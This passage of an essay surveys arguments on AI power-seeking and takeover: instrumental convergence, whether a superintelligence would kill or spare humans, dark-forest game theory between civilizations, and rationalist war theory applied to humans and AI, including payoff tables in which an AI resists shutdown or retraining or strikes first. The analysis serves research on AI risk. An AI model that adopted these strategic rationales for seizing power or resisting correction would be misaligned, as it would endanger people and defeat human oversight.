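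Critics also dispute the tendency to preserve goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has a goal that it is failing to pursue. That seems right once the goal is gone, but it is less convincing beforehand, when the agent still has the goal and can see that dropping it will lead to fewer paperclips. The philosopher Nate Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic question, what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, which he thinks the argument for dangerous convergence needs to answer.

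Gallow and Thorstad agree that the usual argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad could use more money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument has to show that an AI would seek so much power, with so little regard for the consequences, that people would permanently lose control of their future. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries, which seek power but usually don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about their competitors' people.

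These objections refute the claim that danger follows from ignorance about an AI's goals. But companies don't choose goals at random. They want AIs that finish long tasks, run businesses and win contracts, and money, access and time help with all of these. An AI with such goals may have much more reason to gain resources than one with random goals. If training goes well, it may also have scruples. Gallow concludes that people will have to study AIs to find out what they actually want.

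### When nearly absolute power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is true in the idea. He defines one position as more powerful than another if an agent in it can do everything it could do in the other, and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, because it can't do worse there and may do better. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or electricity might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. The argument applies to survival, since a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. It also applies to free information, which an agent can ignore.

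But most real choices open some options and close others, so it may be impossible to say which choice gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should choose the first position, where it is certain to succeed. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

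Tarsney finds an exception for an agent that could gain absolute power, or something close to it. If it can bring about nearly any outcome, it will do well whether it is easy or hard to please. Such power would tempt most agents unless trying to get it would greatly set back their goals or they already expected to do very well. Suppose an AI rates its present prospects at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, total control at 0.95 and a failed attempt at 0. It should try if its chance of success is above 32 percent. If it rates its present prospects at 0.9, the threshold rises to about 95 percent.

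Instrumental convergence is therefore most convincing in the situation assumed by the argument about rivals, where one agent is far ahead of all the others. Among many agents of similar strength, trying to seize power is dangerous and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life. For an agent that is far enough ahead, the danger largely disappears. An AI that behaves well among equals might therefore behave differently once it has none, even with the same goal, so its good record would be less reassuring than it seemed.

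An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings, but are so obliging that any of them could get different toppings just by suggesting them. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as would happen if a machine tried to build factories on fields that farmers wanted to keep.

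### Would it kill people or spare them?

A machine might take control and still leave people alive, but Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to people and other sentient life would destroy everything that lives on Earth. It could put the atoms and energy of living things to other uses, and people left alone might build a second AI to compete with it. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws the conclusion in its title, at least for a superintelligence built with anything like current methods.

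Christiano replied to *But why would the AI kill us?* that such claims need numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain only about a billionth or a trillionth more resources by killing people. Keeping the Earth livable while it built its industry might delay it by a month or so, which he also considered a tiny loss. He still thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but put the chance nearer 50 percent than 99 percent. He complained that the essay didn't explain why it was 50 percent rather than 1 percent.

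The cost depends on what the AI wants and how far it can spread. The table gives rough illustrations.

| What sparing people would cost the AI | Share of everything it could have |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth, if it controls only the Sun | 1 part in 2 billion |
| The whole solar system, if it can settle a galaxy of 200 billion stars | 1 part in 200 billion |
| A month's delay, if it values a billion years equally | 1 part in 12 billion |
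| A month's delay, if it values each year 10 percent less than the one before | 1 part in 110 |
| A one-in-a-million chance that people take everything from it | 1 part in 1 million |

If sparing humanity would take only a billionth of a superintelligence's resources, very slight concern for people would be enough. An AI that valued human survival at a millionth of everything else would gain a thousand times more by sparing people than it would lose. Training on human writing and human approval might well leave that much concern, even if the AI's main goal came out wrong.

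Yudkowsky doesn't think a superintelligence would spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. He has compared the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, and very rich people don't give $77 to everyone who would like it. If the AI has no concern at all for people, he must be right, since it would then have no reason to give up anything for them. The disagreement is over how likely it is that its concern would be exactly zero. Even a trace of concern might not be much comfort, because the AI might care about people in a way they would hate, as someone who loves dogs may breed them into shapes that make it hard for them to breathe. Christiano, too, thinks an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want.

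Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, considers why AIs might kill people even if sparing them would take few resources. An impatient AI might refuse to slow down. Several AIs might compete to expand and fail to agree on a limit. If their industry doubled every month, an AI that paused for a month to protect people would end up half the size of its competitors. An AI might also kill people by mistake, or be too limited to bother with small benefits. However, an impatient AI that doesn't value the distant future has less to gain from taking over, especially if the takeover is slow, and should be more willing to accept a deal from people.

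A deal would be most useful while people still had something to offer. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 60 percent chance of seizing everything by force and would get nothing if it failed. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should prefer a guaranteed 70 percent of the resources, and people could keep the rest. Either side might break its promise, but once the AI had passed the threshold, people could not enforce the deal. They would then depend on the AI wanting to keep its word, or expecting that somebody stronger, such as a member of Bostrom's cosmic host, might punish it for breaking it.

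The last row of the table is a more serious problem for Christiano's side than the value of human atoms. If people left alone have even a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that takes everything, the AI's expected loss from that risk is about two thousand times its loss from leaving them the sunlight. But the AI could remove the risk without killing people by taking over their computers and factories and letting them live otherwise comfortable lives, which would take little material. People would survive, but they might never leave the Earth or invent anything the AI considered dangerous. The AI's controls would also have to work for as long as it intended to pursue its goal, which might be billions of years.

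## The case for destroying rivals out of prudence

A leader that wishes others no harm might still attack them because it can't tell what they will do when they are stronger. Wisdom might not remove this motive, since wise agents presumably want to survive too.

### Harrison's argument

Harrison gave an early version of the argument in the textbook *Cosmology*, first published in 1981. Even a species that had mastered its own aggression, like Carl Sagan's peaceful survivors, might see any other species trying to expand through the galaxy as a threat and destroy it early out of prudence. The book discusses "galactic selection" just after galactic colonization, and the term suits a process in which species that try to expand die out and the rest survive.

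Acting early makes sense because expansion multiplies the number of targets. A species that starts with one star system and doubles the number it occupies every 1,000 years would have about a thousand after 10,000 years and about a million after 20,000. A single attack might be enough at the beginning, but later the attacker would have to find and destroy every colony, and any it missed could start again.

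Under Harrison's argument, only species that expand risk being destroyed, but expansion is not reliable evidence of hostile intent. Naudé quotes a suggestion by Miller and Felton that a peaceful species might settle the stars around it in self-defense, because evolution could produce a conqueror somewhere else. A species that destroyed expanding rivals would see the new colonies but not the reason for them. It would also need weapons that could reach other stars, which would make it look dangerous to any other species with the same policy. The policy is therefore safest for a species that is far ahead of all others.

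### The premises of the dark forest

Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest* extends the argument beyond expanding species. The dark forest hypothesis, named after the novel, is the idea that civilizations hide because any other that notices them will destroy them out of fear. Liu compares each civilization to an armed hunter creeping through the trees. If the hunter finds anyone else, even a baby or an old man, all he can do is "open fire and eliminate them".

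Chao Yu presented the idea as a solution to the Fermi paradox in a 2015 paper, *The Dark Forest Rule*. The premises of the novel and of Yu's paper, which Naudé summarizes, come to four:

1. Survival is a civilization's first need.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. No civilization can be certain of another's intentions.
4. A weak civilization may suddenly leap ahead of a stronger one.

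Two civilizations can both survive, so wanting to survive doesn't by itself put them in conflict, but limited resources might. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, calculate that if humanity's power capacity grew by 1 percent a year, it would match the output of a star in about 3,000 years. Neighbors that kept growing like this would soon want the same stars. But growth can stop, and a civilization that needs more material can get it more easily than by attacking someone. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, an analysis of preventive attacks between stars, points out that anyone who can live aboard a starship must already be very good at recycling. Such travelers might also find asteroids and giant planets more useful than an inhabited world.

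Even two peaceful civilizations can come into conflict, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Each also knows that the other has the same doubt and might attack because of it. Promises don't help much, because a hostile civilization would make the same ones. Rivals on Earth can inspect each other's bases and build trust over years of small agreements, but civilizations 100 light-years apart would wait 200 years for the answer to a single question.

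### How the singularity makes waiting dangerous

If a primitive neighbor could not leap ahead suddenly, a leader could watch it and attack only if it began to catch up. The singularity matters to the argument because it might make waiting unsafe.

Korhonen estimates that if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart. Even if the leader's weapon traveled at close to the speed of light, the leader's information about its target would be at least 400 years out of date when the weapon arrived. With only 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be almost 900 years. The table shows how much the weaker civilization might change in 400 years.

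| Growth of the weaker civilization | Its capability after 400 years |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percent a year | 1.04 times what the leader saw |
| 2 percent a year | About 2,750 times what the leader saw |
| An intelligence explosion | Anything up to the physical limits |

A leader a million times more capable than its neighbor could safely ignore it if the neighbor grew at a steady 2 percent a year, because catching up would take about 700 years even if the leader stood still. The leader couldn't rely on that margin if the neighbor might go through an intelligence explosion, and waiting would give the neighbor more time to have one.

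The danger is smaller if the leader has already reached the limits of technology, because a newcomer can't surpass it. It is also smaller if the leader has spread to so many stars that no single attack could destroy it. A rival's sudden leap in technology is most frightening to a civilization that lives on one planet or around one star, because that civilization could lose everything at once.

A leap might also happen too soon for the leader to prevent it. Suppose a species has an intelligence explosion 150 years after its first radio broadcast. Even with a weapon that traveled at nearly the speed of light, an attacker would have to be within 75 light-years to hear the broadcast and strike in time. More distant attackers would have to launch before the broadcast reached them, perhaps when they first saw signs of life in a planet's atmosphere. If only one in a thousand planets with life ever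 produced a technological species, they would have to sterilize about a thousand planets to prevent one rival.

An old civilization could instead station a probe near each planet that worried it. The probe could detect a leap in hours rather than centuries, so the civilization wouldn't have to attack on suspicion alone. But the probe would have to decide whether to attack without waiting for instructions from home. If the intelligence explosion was fast enough, the probe might also be too late to defeat its opponent.

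Reiss and Feng describe a stranger way for a rival to surprise a leader. Time passes more slowly aboard a ship traveling close to the speed of light, so a civilization living on such ships could cross the galaxy within a lifetime. If it experienced one year for every 10,000 on Earth, humans would go from hunting and gathering to launching interstellar probes in about one of its years. Its ships would also be vulnerable. A 100-kilogram object drifting in a ship's path would hit with roughly the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the ship could move less than 50,000 kilometers sideways in an Earth year.

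Reiss and Feng argue that such a civilization would have a strong motive to hide or to send probes to destroy possible enemies first. It could reduce the danger by flying unpredictably, because an attacker would need to know its path in advance. The scenario also depends on a civilization choosing to live this way. But it shows that a leader could face a sudden threat without any intelligence explosion, if its rivals progressed quickly relative to its reaction time.

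### A game in which striking always wins

Naudé presents the argument for striking as two simple games, based on an essay by Shehab Yasser. In one, Earth decides whether to broadcast its existence to a civilization near Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun. If Earth broadcasts, the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. Replying and staying silent are both worth 0 to them, while striking is worth a positive amount, g, because it removes a possible future attacker. They therefore strike, and Earth gets −1. Earth can foresee this, so it stays silent and gets 0.

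The other game begins after the aliens have detected Earth. They can strike at once or do nothing, in which case Earth gets a chance to strike them.

| What happens | Payoff to the aliens | Payoff to Earth |
|---|---|---|
| The aliens strike | g | −1 |
| The aliens do nothing and Earth strikes | −1 | g |
| Both do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The game can be solved by starting with the last decision, which is Earth's. If the aliens do nothing, Earth gets g if it strikes and 0 if it doesn't, so it strikes. The aliens therefore expect −1 if they do nothing and g if they strike immediately, so they strike. Naudé quotes Yasser's conclusion: "If a civilization can destroy another, it will."

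The conclusion follows from the payoffs, but they already include most of what needs to be proved. In the game, an attacker gives up nothing to strike, always succeeds and never provokes retaliation. It also always ends up better off, because g is positive and peace is worth nothing. In reality, a living neighbor might be valuable as a source of knowledge or trade. Naudé notes that a civilization would be careful about striking because that could reveal its location, but his game doesn't include that risk.

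A small risk to the attacker can reverse the result. A civilization's own destruction has a payoff of −1, so removing a neighbor that has a 5 percent chance of destroying it should be worth about 0.05. If the strike also has a 10 percent chance of getting the attacker destroyed, through retaliation or exposure, it is worth about 0.05 − 0.10, or −0.05. If Earth faces the same odds, it prefers to do nothing when its turn comes. The aliens can foresee that, so they do nothing either.

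Naudé concludes from this danger that humanity should develop AI faster as a precaution. But if the dark forest premises are right, a frightened neighbor would most want to destroy a species approaching an intelligence explosion. Faster development would help only if humanity became able to defend itself before a weapon arrived.

### The Hobbesian trap

In a Hobbesian trap, two parties that would both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will attack first. Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis applied the idea to aliens in a 2018 paper, *A game of stars*. According to *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), they adapted a two-player game that models the Cold War to first contact, where the two sides can communicate little.

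The following payoffs are made up to illustrate the trap. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| A strikes | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Peace gives each side 10, the best result for either. If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too, because striking would give it only 9. But if B strikes, A gets 0 for waiting and 3 for striking. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B will strike. Waiting is then worth 5 on average and striking is worth 6, so A should strike even though it would rather have peace.

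More generally, if p is the chance that B strikes, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) to A and striking is worth 9(1 − p) + 3p, or 9 − 6p. Waiting is better only if p is below 25 percent. Game theorists would call war the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning roughly that striking is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do.

Suspicion between two peaceful civilizations can push p over the limit. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is hostile and will strike no matter what. That alone isn't enough to make A strike. But A may also think there is a 17 percent chance that B, if peaceful, will strike out of fear. The total chance that B will strike is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.17, or just over 25 percent. B can reason the same way about A.

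This differs from Naudé's game, where a side gains by striking even if the other is certain to be peaceful. In the trap, anything that makes both sides more confident of peace could prevent a war. Humans and an AI could fall into the same trap, though they could talk to each other without waiting centuries for a reply.

The trap also depends on the difference between the 3 and the 0 in the table, which assumes that striking gives A some protection from an attack by B. If B's weapon is already on its way from another star, destroying B won't stop it. A would be hit either way, so both numbers should be about 0. Waiting would then be worth 10(1 − p) and striking 9(1 − p), so waiting would be better unless B was certain to strike. Fear is therefore a reason to strike only if the weapon can arrive before the other side launches its own. That is much harder between distant stars than it was between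 the United States and the Soviet Union, whose bombers and missiles could reach the other country in hours or less.

### Retaliation, survivors and witnesses

People also made the argument from prudence during the Cold War. In 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presented President Eisenhower with a plan to start a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. Korhonen reconstructs the reasoning behind such proposals. If there is always some chance of war, one will happen eventually, and it is better to fight it now than later, when both sides will have more weapons and the war will be worse.

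This reasoning works only if the danger persists. If the chance of war is 0.1 percent every year, the chance of at least one war in 5,000 years is over 99 percent. But if the yearly chance halves every century, perhaps because the two sides get used to each other, the total chance never rises above about 18 percent, however long they wait. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought the war that the planners thought they should start early.

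Korhonen thinks deterrence was a major reason for this and should work between civilizations too. Destroying a victim that could never harm the attacker wouldn't make the attacker any safer, and a victim that could harm the attacker might retaliate. A supporter of the dark forest would reply that the attacker should strike while its victim is still weak but might become dangerous later. The delay between observation and attack makes this difficult, because the sudden leap that the attacker fears might happen before its fleet arrives. A fleet sent to destroy a primitive society might find one that is centuries ahead of its attackers.

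The victim might retaliate with simple weapons. A one-ton probe traveling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half the estimated yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. An attacker that lived on one planet could therefore suffer terribly if it left even a few survivors with a working spacecraft. Korhonen expects humans to have their first permanent settlements in space within 100 to 200 years, after which destroying the Earth wouldn't be enough to kill everyone.

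Survivors could also rebuild. If 5,000 people were left and their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, there would be 7 billion of them in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives just over 700 years, but that would require growth of 2 percent.) A neighbor that might have been peaceful would then have a good reason to hate the attacker.

To escape punishment, the attacker has to identify everything that matters, hit it hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking any other civilization that might be watching. Even if the attacker is 95 percent certain of meeting each condition, the chance that at least one fails is 18.5 percent (1 − 0.95⁴). At 90 percent certainty, that chance rises to 34 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent, the attacker would need to be about 99.75 percent certain of each condition.

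Korhonen treats these figures as the chance of a counterattack, which probably overstates it, since survivors might not know who had attacked them or might prefer to hide. But the risk needn't be very large to deter an attack. He cites an estimate that the ability to destroy any ten cities would be enough for the United States and Russia to deter each other. The ten largest American cities held about 8 percent of the country's population, so he suggests that the threat of losing between 1 and 10 percent of everything they had might also deter other advanced civilizations.

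A frightened leader, however, would compare the risk of attacking with the risk of leaving its neighbor alone. An 18.5 percent chance of punishment might seem worth accepting if it thought the neighbor had a 30 percent chance of eventually destroying it, but attacking would be reckless if it thought that chance was 1 percent. Korhonen's calculation weakens the case for attacking every civilization as soon as it appears, but not for attacking one known to be hostile.

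An attacker might also misjudge its target. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who arrives at a modern seaside resort, sees the sailing boats and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear. An advanced civilization could even fake a primitive one as bait to find and destroy aggressive neighbors. Attacking the source of a seemingly primitive radio signal would then be riskier than it looked. The civilization that set the trap would also be attacking out of prudence, but it would attack only civilizations that had shown themselves to be dangerous.

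The dark forest premises also apply to a civilization's own colonies. Colonists around another star would be distant and independent, and their parent civilization couldn't be sure of their intentions or control how fast they developed. A civilization that took the premises seriously might never found a colony, because it would be creating a rival. Korhonen suggests that the greatest danger to an aggressive civilization could be members of its own species, who would compete for the same habitats and might also fear being caught up in retaliation against it.

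### What one neighbor reveals about others

Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, offer a more hopeful way out of the Hobbesian trap. They argue that finding a civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist undetected. If so many civilizations can exist without destroying each other, something may be preventing them from attacking. Each neighbor could then assume that the other was unlikely to strike, so neither would have to strike first out of fear.

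Finding one civilization near Earth would be strong evidence that the galaxy contains many. Suppose the galaxy is a disk 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick. If it contained ten other civilizations at random places, the chance that at least one lay within 100 light-years of Earth would be about 1 in 190,000. If it contained a million, the chance would be about 41 percent. Finding a neighbor that close would therefore favor a million civilizations over ten by almost 80,000 to 1. Even someone who had been fairly confident that civilizations were rare would have to change their mind.

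The existence of many civilizations would be weaker evidence of peace between them. Most of them might have survived because nobody had noticed them, as the dark forest hypothesis predicts. Two civilizations that had just found each other would have lost that protection. Humans have been sending out radio signals for little more than a century, so their survival so far is little evidence of how civilizations treat those they notice. The survival of a neighbor that had been easy to see for a million years would be much better evidence.

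Dam points out that Jebari and Asker leave the mechanism open. One possibility is that aggressors fear witnesses, as Korhonen suggests. The reassurance also works only if both sides accept it. In the illustrative game above, each civilization would have to believe that the other had less than a 25 percent chance of striking. If one hadn't thought of the argument or wasn't convinced by it, the other would still have reason to worry.

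### Unknown neighbors and the limits of any general rule

Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume a known set of players. Naudé's games have only two players. A real civilization can never be certain that it has found all its neighbors, and a neighbor it has missed might attack it, help it, or destroy the civilization it is worried about. Dam asks how likely such interference can be before the answer from the two-player game becomes unreliable.

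His main example favors striking. A civilization has located a neighbor that is certain to attack it in every period after the first. The civilization has a 90 percent chance of surviving a period in which nobody attacks. Each attack by the neighbor has a 99 percent chance of destroying the civilization, and each of the civilization's strikes has a 90 percent chance of destroying the neighbor. Over the first three periods, the civilization can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of about 0.72 periods from striking.

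Now suppose that unseen civilizations behave in the way that is worst for a striker: they destroy the hostile neighbor at the start whether or not the civilization strikes, then help the civilization survive if it has held back and attack it if it has struck. The civilization can then expect nearly 2.8 periods if it holds back but only about 1.9 if it strikes, a loss of up to 0.9. If w is the chance that unseen civilizations act like this, the gain and loss from striking balance when 0.722 × (1 − w) = 0.9 × w, which gives w = 0.445.

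| Number of later periods | Highest chance of interference at which striking is sure to be the better bet | The same if no unseen civilization would help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Up to the threshold, striking gives the longer expected survival whatever the civilization believes about how others would interfere. Above it, the better choice depends on those beliefs. Even a civilization certain that others would interfere would still be right to strike if it expected them to treat it the same way whatever it did.

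The threshold falls to 0.039 over 200 periods because the possible value of help keeps growing. Striking gains the civilization only about seven periods of survival, however far ahead it looks, because it has a 10 percent chance of dying in each period. A sufficiently powerful helper could in principle keep it alive for nearly all 200. The very low threshold therefore depends on the possibility that an unseen civilization is extremely generous and capable. If none would help, the threshold stays close to 0.47.

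The threshold also depends on how close an unseen neighbor could be. These figures allow for one near enough to respond almost immediately. If the civilization could assume that nobody was close enough to respond before the fifth period, the threshold over six periods would rise from 0.398 to 0.768. Dam argues that it could never be certain of this, because it could always have missed someone nearby. But a civilization that had searched its neighborhood for a million years might reasonably be confident that it hadn't.

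The possibility of unseen witnesses undermines a general case for restraint as much as one for striking, because the threshold in Dam's result is below one half for every choice, including doing nothing. Two-player reasoning might show that a civilization should leave a harmless neighbor alone, but if there is an even chance that others will interfere, some beliefs about them favor striking. The only exception is a civilization that knows every other choice would destroy it.

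Dam gives an example in which attacking a harmless neighbor helps the attacker survive. A strong predator has found a civilization and can make only one attack. It values attacking the civilization at 0.891 and attacking someone else at 0.847, so it will attack the civilization. But if the civilization strikes its harmless neighbor, the strike reveals its position to a second, much weaker predator, which attacks the civilization first and has about a 10 percent chance of destroying it. Because its target may already be gone, the strong predator now values attacking the civilization at 0.803, so it attacks someone else. On average, the civilization is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven periods if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

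No sensible civilization would attack a neighbor in the hope of attracting a weak predator. That example is contrived, as is the one in which a stranger destroys a civilization's enemy and then helps the civilization only if it held back. Dam writes that his results "recommend no course". Either striking or restraint may still be wiser in practice, because some beliefs about unseen civilizations may be much more reasonable than others. Korhonen expects witnesses to be more likely to punish aggressors than to reward them, which would be a good reason for restraint, but nobody has observed another civilization to test this.

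## War between people and machines

Unlike civilizations around different stars, people and a machine on the same planet could talk within seconds, inspect each other's factories and trade, which should make it easier to avoid a war that neither wants. But they would also be close enough that a surprise attack might succeed before the victim could respond.

Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that writers on AI risk have concentrated on machines that carry out an assigned objective in a harmful way. He thinks they have neglected the possibility that a machine would see people as a threat and deliberately try to eliminate them. Political scientists have long studied how fear leads states to war, and some of their work also applies to machines.

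### Why enemies usually settle

Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war is hard to explain if both sides are rational. Fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over, so there should be a settlement that both prefer. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Suppose an AI and humanity each have a 50 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes all the resources, and the war destroys 20 percent of them. Each side can expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting (0.5 × 80). Both would do better with an even split, or any other split that gives each of them more than 40 percent, whether or not they like each other or share any goals.

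The weaker side may not get much, though. If the AI had a 90 percent chance of winning, humanity could expect only 8 percent from a war and would have to settle for between 8 and 28 percent. If the AI were almost certain to win a war that destroyed almost nothing, humanity's share could be close to zero. Goldstein therefore leaves out machines that are dramatically stronger than people, because they wouldn't bargain with us, just as people don't bargain with ants when they step on anthills. The theory applies best to an AI that is dangerous but not yet that strong.

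Fearon gave two main reasons why rational enemies might still fight. One is that each side has information the other lacks and a reason to mislead the other about it. If both sides in the even contest believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent from fighting, and no split can give both of them that much. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side's chances were about even if it attacked immediately. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining their war plans could have ruined those plans.

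Goldstein expects this problem to be worse with AI. Nobody can judge how well a machine would fight from its score on a multiple-choice test. There has never been a war between people and machines, and some weapons, such as biological ones, might not harm an AI. Uncertainty alone isn't enough to cause a war, because two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on the odds. But Goldstein thinks people may be overconfident. Many regard AI as a tool that will always obey, so they may see no need to bargain with it. The AI could try to prove its strength, but if it showed people how it would break into their computers, they could fix the weakness.

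### When one side is growing stronger

Fearon's other reason is that the two sides may be unable to make promises that bind them later. Suppose people and an AI have resources worth 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would destroy 20 percent of the resources in both years, and the winner would take the rest. People have an 80 percent chance of winning now, but the AI will improve so much by next year that their chance will fall to 20 percent.

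If people attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 160, or 128. If they keep the peace, the most the AI can give them this year is 100. Next year the AI will be stronger and will have to give them only what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 80, or 16. Peace is therefore worth at most 116 to them.

| | People's total | The AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 128 | 32 |
| The most generous peace that people can rely on | 116 | 84 |
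| A 65–35 split in both years | 130 | 70 |

People therefore attack, although both sides would do better with a 65–35 split. The AI can promise that split, but next year it would have no reason to give people 65 when 16 would be enough to prevent a war. If the AI foresees the attack, it may strike first.

Both sides in this example judge the odds and each other's goals correctly, and people don't even expect the AI to attack them next year. Fearon pointed out that a declining state may start a war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

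The risk of war depends heavily on how fast each side's chances of winning change. In the example, peace would be possible if people still had at least a 35 percent chance of winning next year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers rivals who bargain over endless rounds and care about the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys 20 percent of the resources, his formula implies that a drop of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chances between rounds would cause war. A fall from 80 to 20 percent in one round would do it, but the same fall in three equal steps need not. A round is roughly the time it takes to make a new deal or launch an attack, and an intelligence explosion could cause the whole fall within that time.

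The side that is growing stronger can sometimes avoid a war by giving up some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI might likewise accept a limit on its improvement, and Goldstein recommends that people cap the growth of AI capabilities. But he warns that such bargains are hard to make because they change who is stronger. An AI that accepts an off switch has less power in every later negotiation. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands from Finland, which refused partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

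A large advantage to striking first also makes promises hard to trust. Fearon imagined two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, even if they meet every day, because the one who is killed can't retaliate later. In the even contest between people and an AI, if a surprise attack gave either side more than a 62.5 percent chance of winning, each could expect more than half of everything by attacking first, and no split would satisfy both. Fearon doubted that this often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought such an advantage more likely makes other disputes harder to settle.

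Goldstein also worries that a war between people and machines would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a river or a border, or avoid using certain weapons, because each expects the other to do the same. An AI may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return, and its data centers may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be about its borders. That might make a war less destructive, but it might also help the AIs organize. He also suggests building AIs that think in very different ways so that they find it harder to act together.

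### A game in which both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a situation in which peace is even harder to reach. People and an AI whose goals partly conflict with theirs can each attack or leave the other alone. Attacks by people include switching the AI off or retraining it to have different goals, and attacks by the AI include anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals. The first number in each pair is the people's payoff.

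| | The AI leaves people alone | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| People attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

If the AI leaves people alone, they get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. People therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. In the Hobbesian trap, each side would choose peace if it trusted the other, but here each side would gain by attacking even if it trusted the other to stay peaceful.

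The numbers are made up, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would give a different game, but they think these are plausible because the law treats an AI as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would prefer to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and the police and courts would take the company's side. The company keeps the benefit of replacing the AI, while everyone shares the danger that it will fight back. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, since it already expects its owner to switch it off.

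Governments could forbid companies to delete their AIs, but Salib and Goldstein think this would be too fragile. The rule would benefit AIs only at people's expense, so people would be tempted to repeal it. The two sides may also have too little to share. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to rebellion, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

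They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to fight, because the winner of a war could abolish the courts, but they could enforce billions of ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In the example, each deal is worth 3 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends the trade forever. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than the attack would have gained.

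Repeated dealings might help people and AIs avoid war because they could trade, and a trading partner can be worth more alive than everything an attacker could take from it. Repeated dealings can't help the gunslingers, who get nothing from each other except safety.

The argument requires both sides to be patient. Salib and Goldstein write that if the two sides care less about later gains, they will generally just need more deals before trade beats war. But this holds only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. Trade is better only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per deal, or about 20 percent a year at one deal a day. The same calculation applies to a small daily chance that trade will end for some other reason.

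Mutual fear could still cause a war. If trade is worth 5,100 to each side, it is the better choice only when the other side's chance of attacking is below about 9 percent. If trade is worth 50,000, that limit rises to about 98 percent. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous, so they think moderate suspicion wouldn't matter. They also hope that granting the rights would show AIs that people intend to cooperate.

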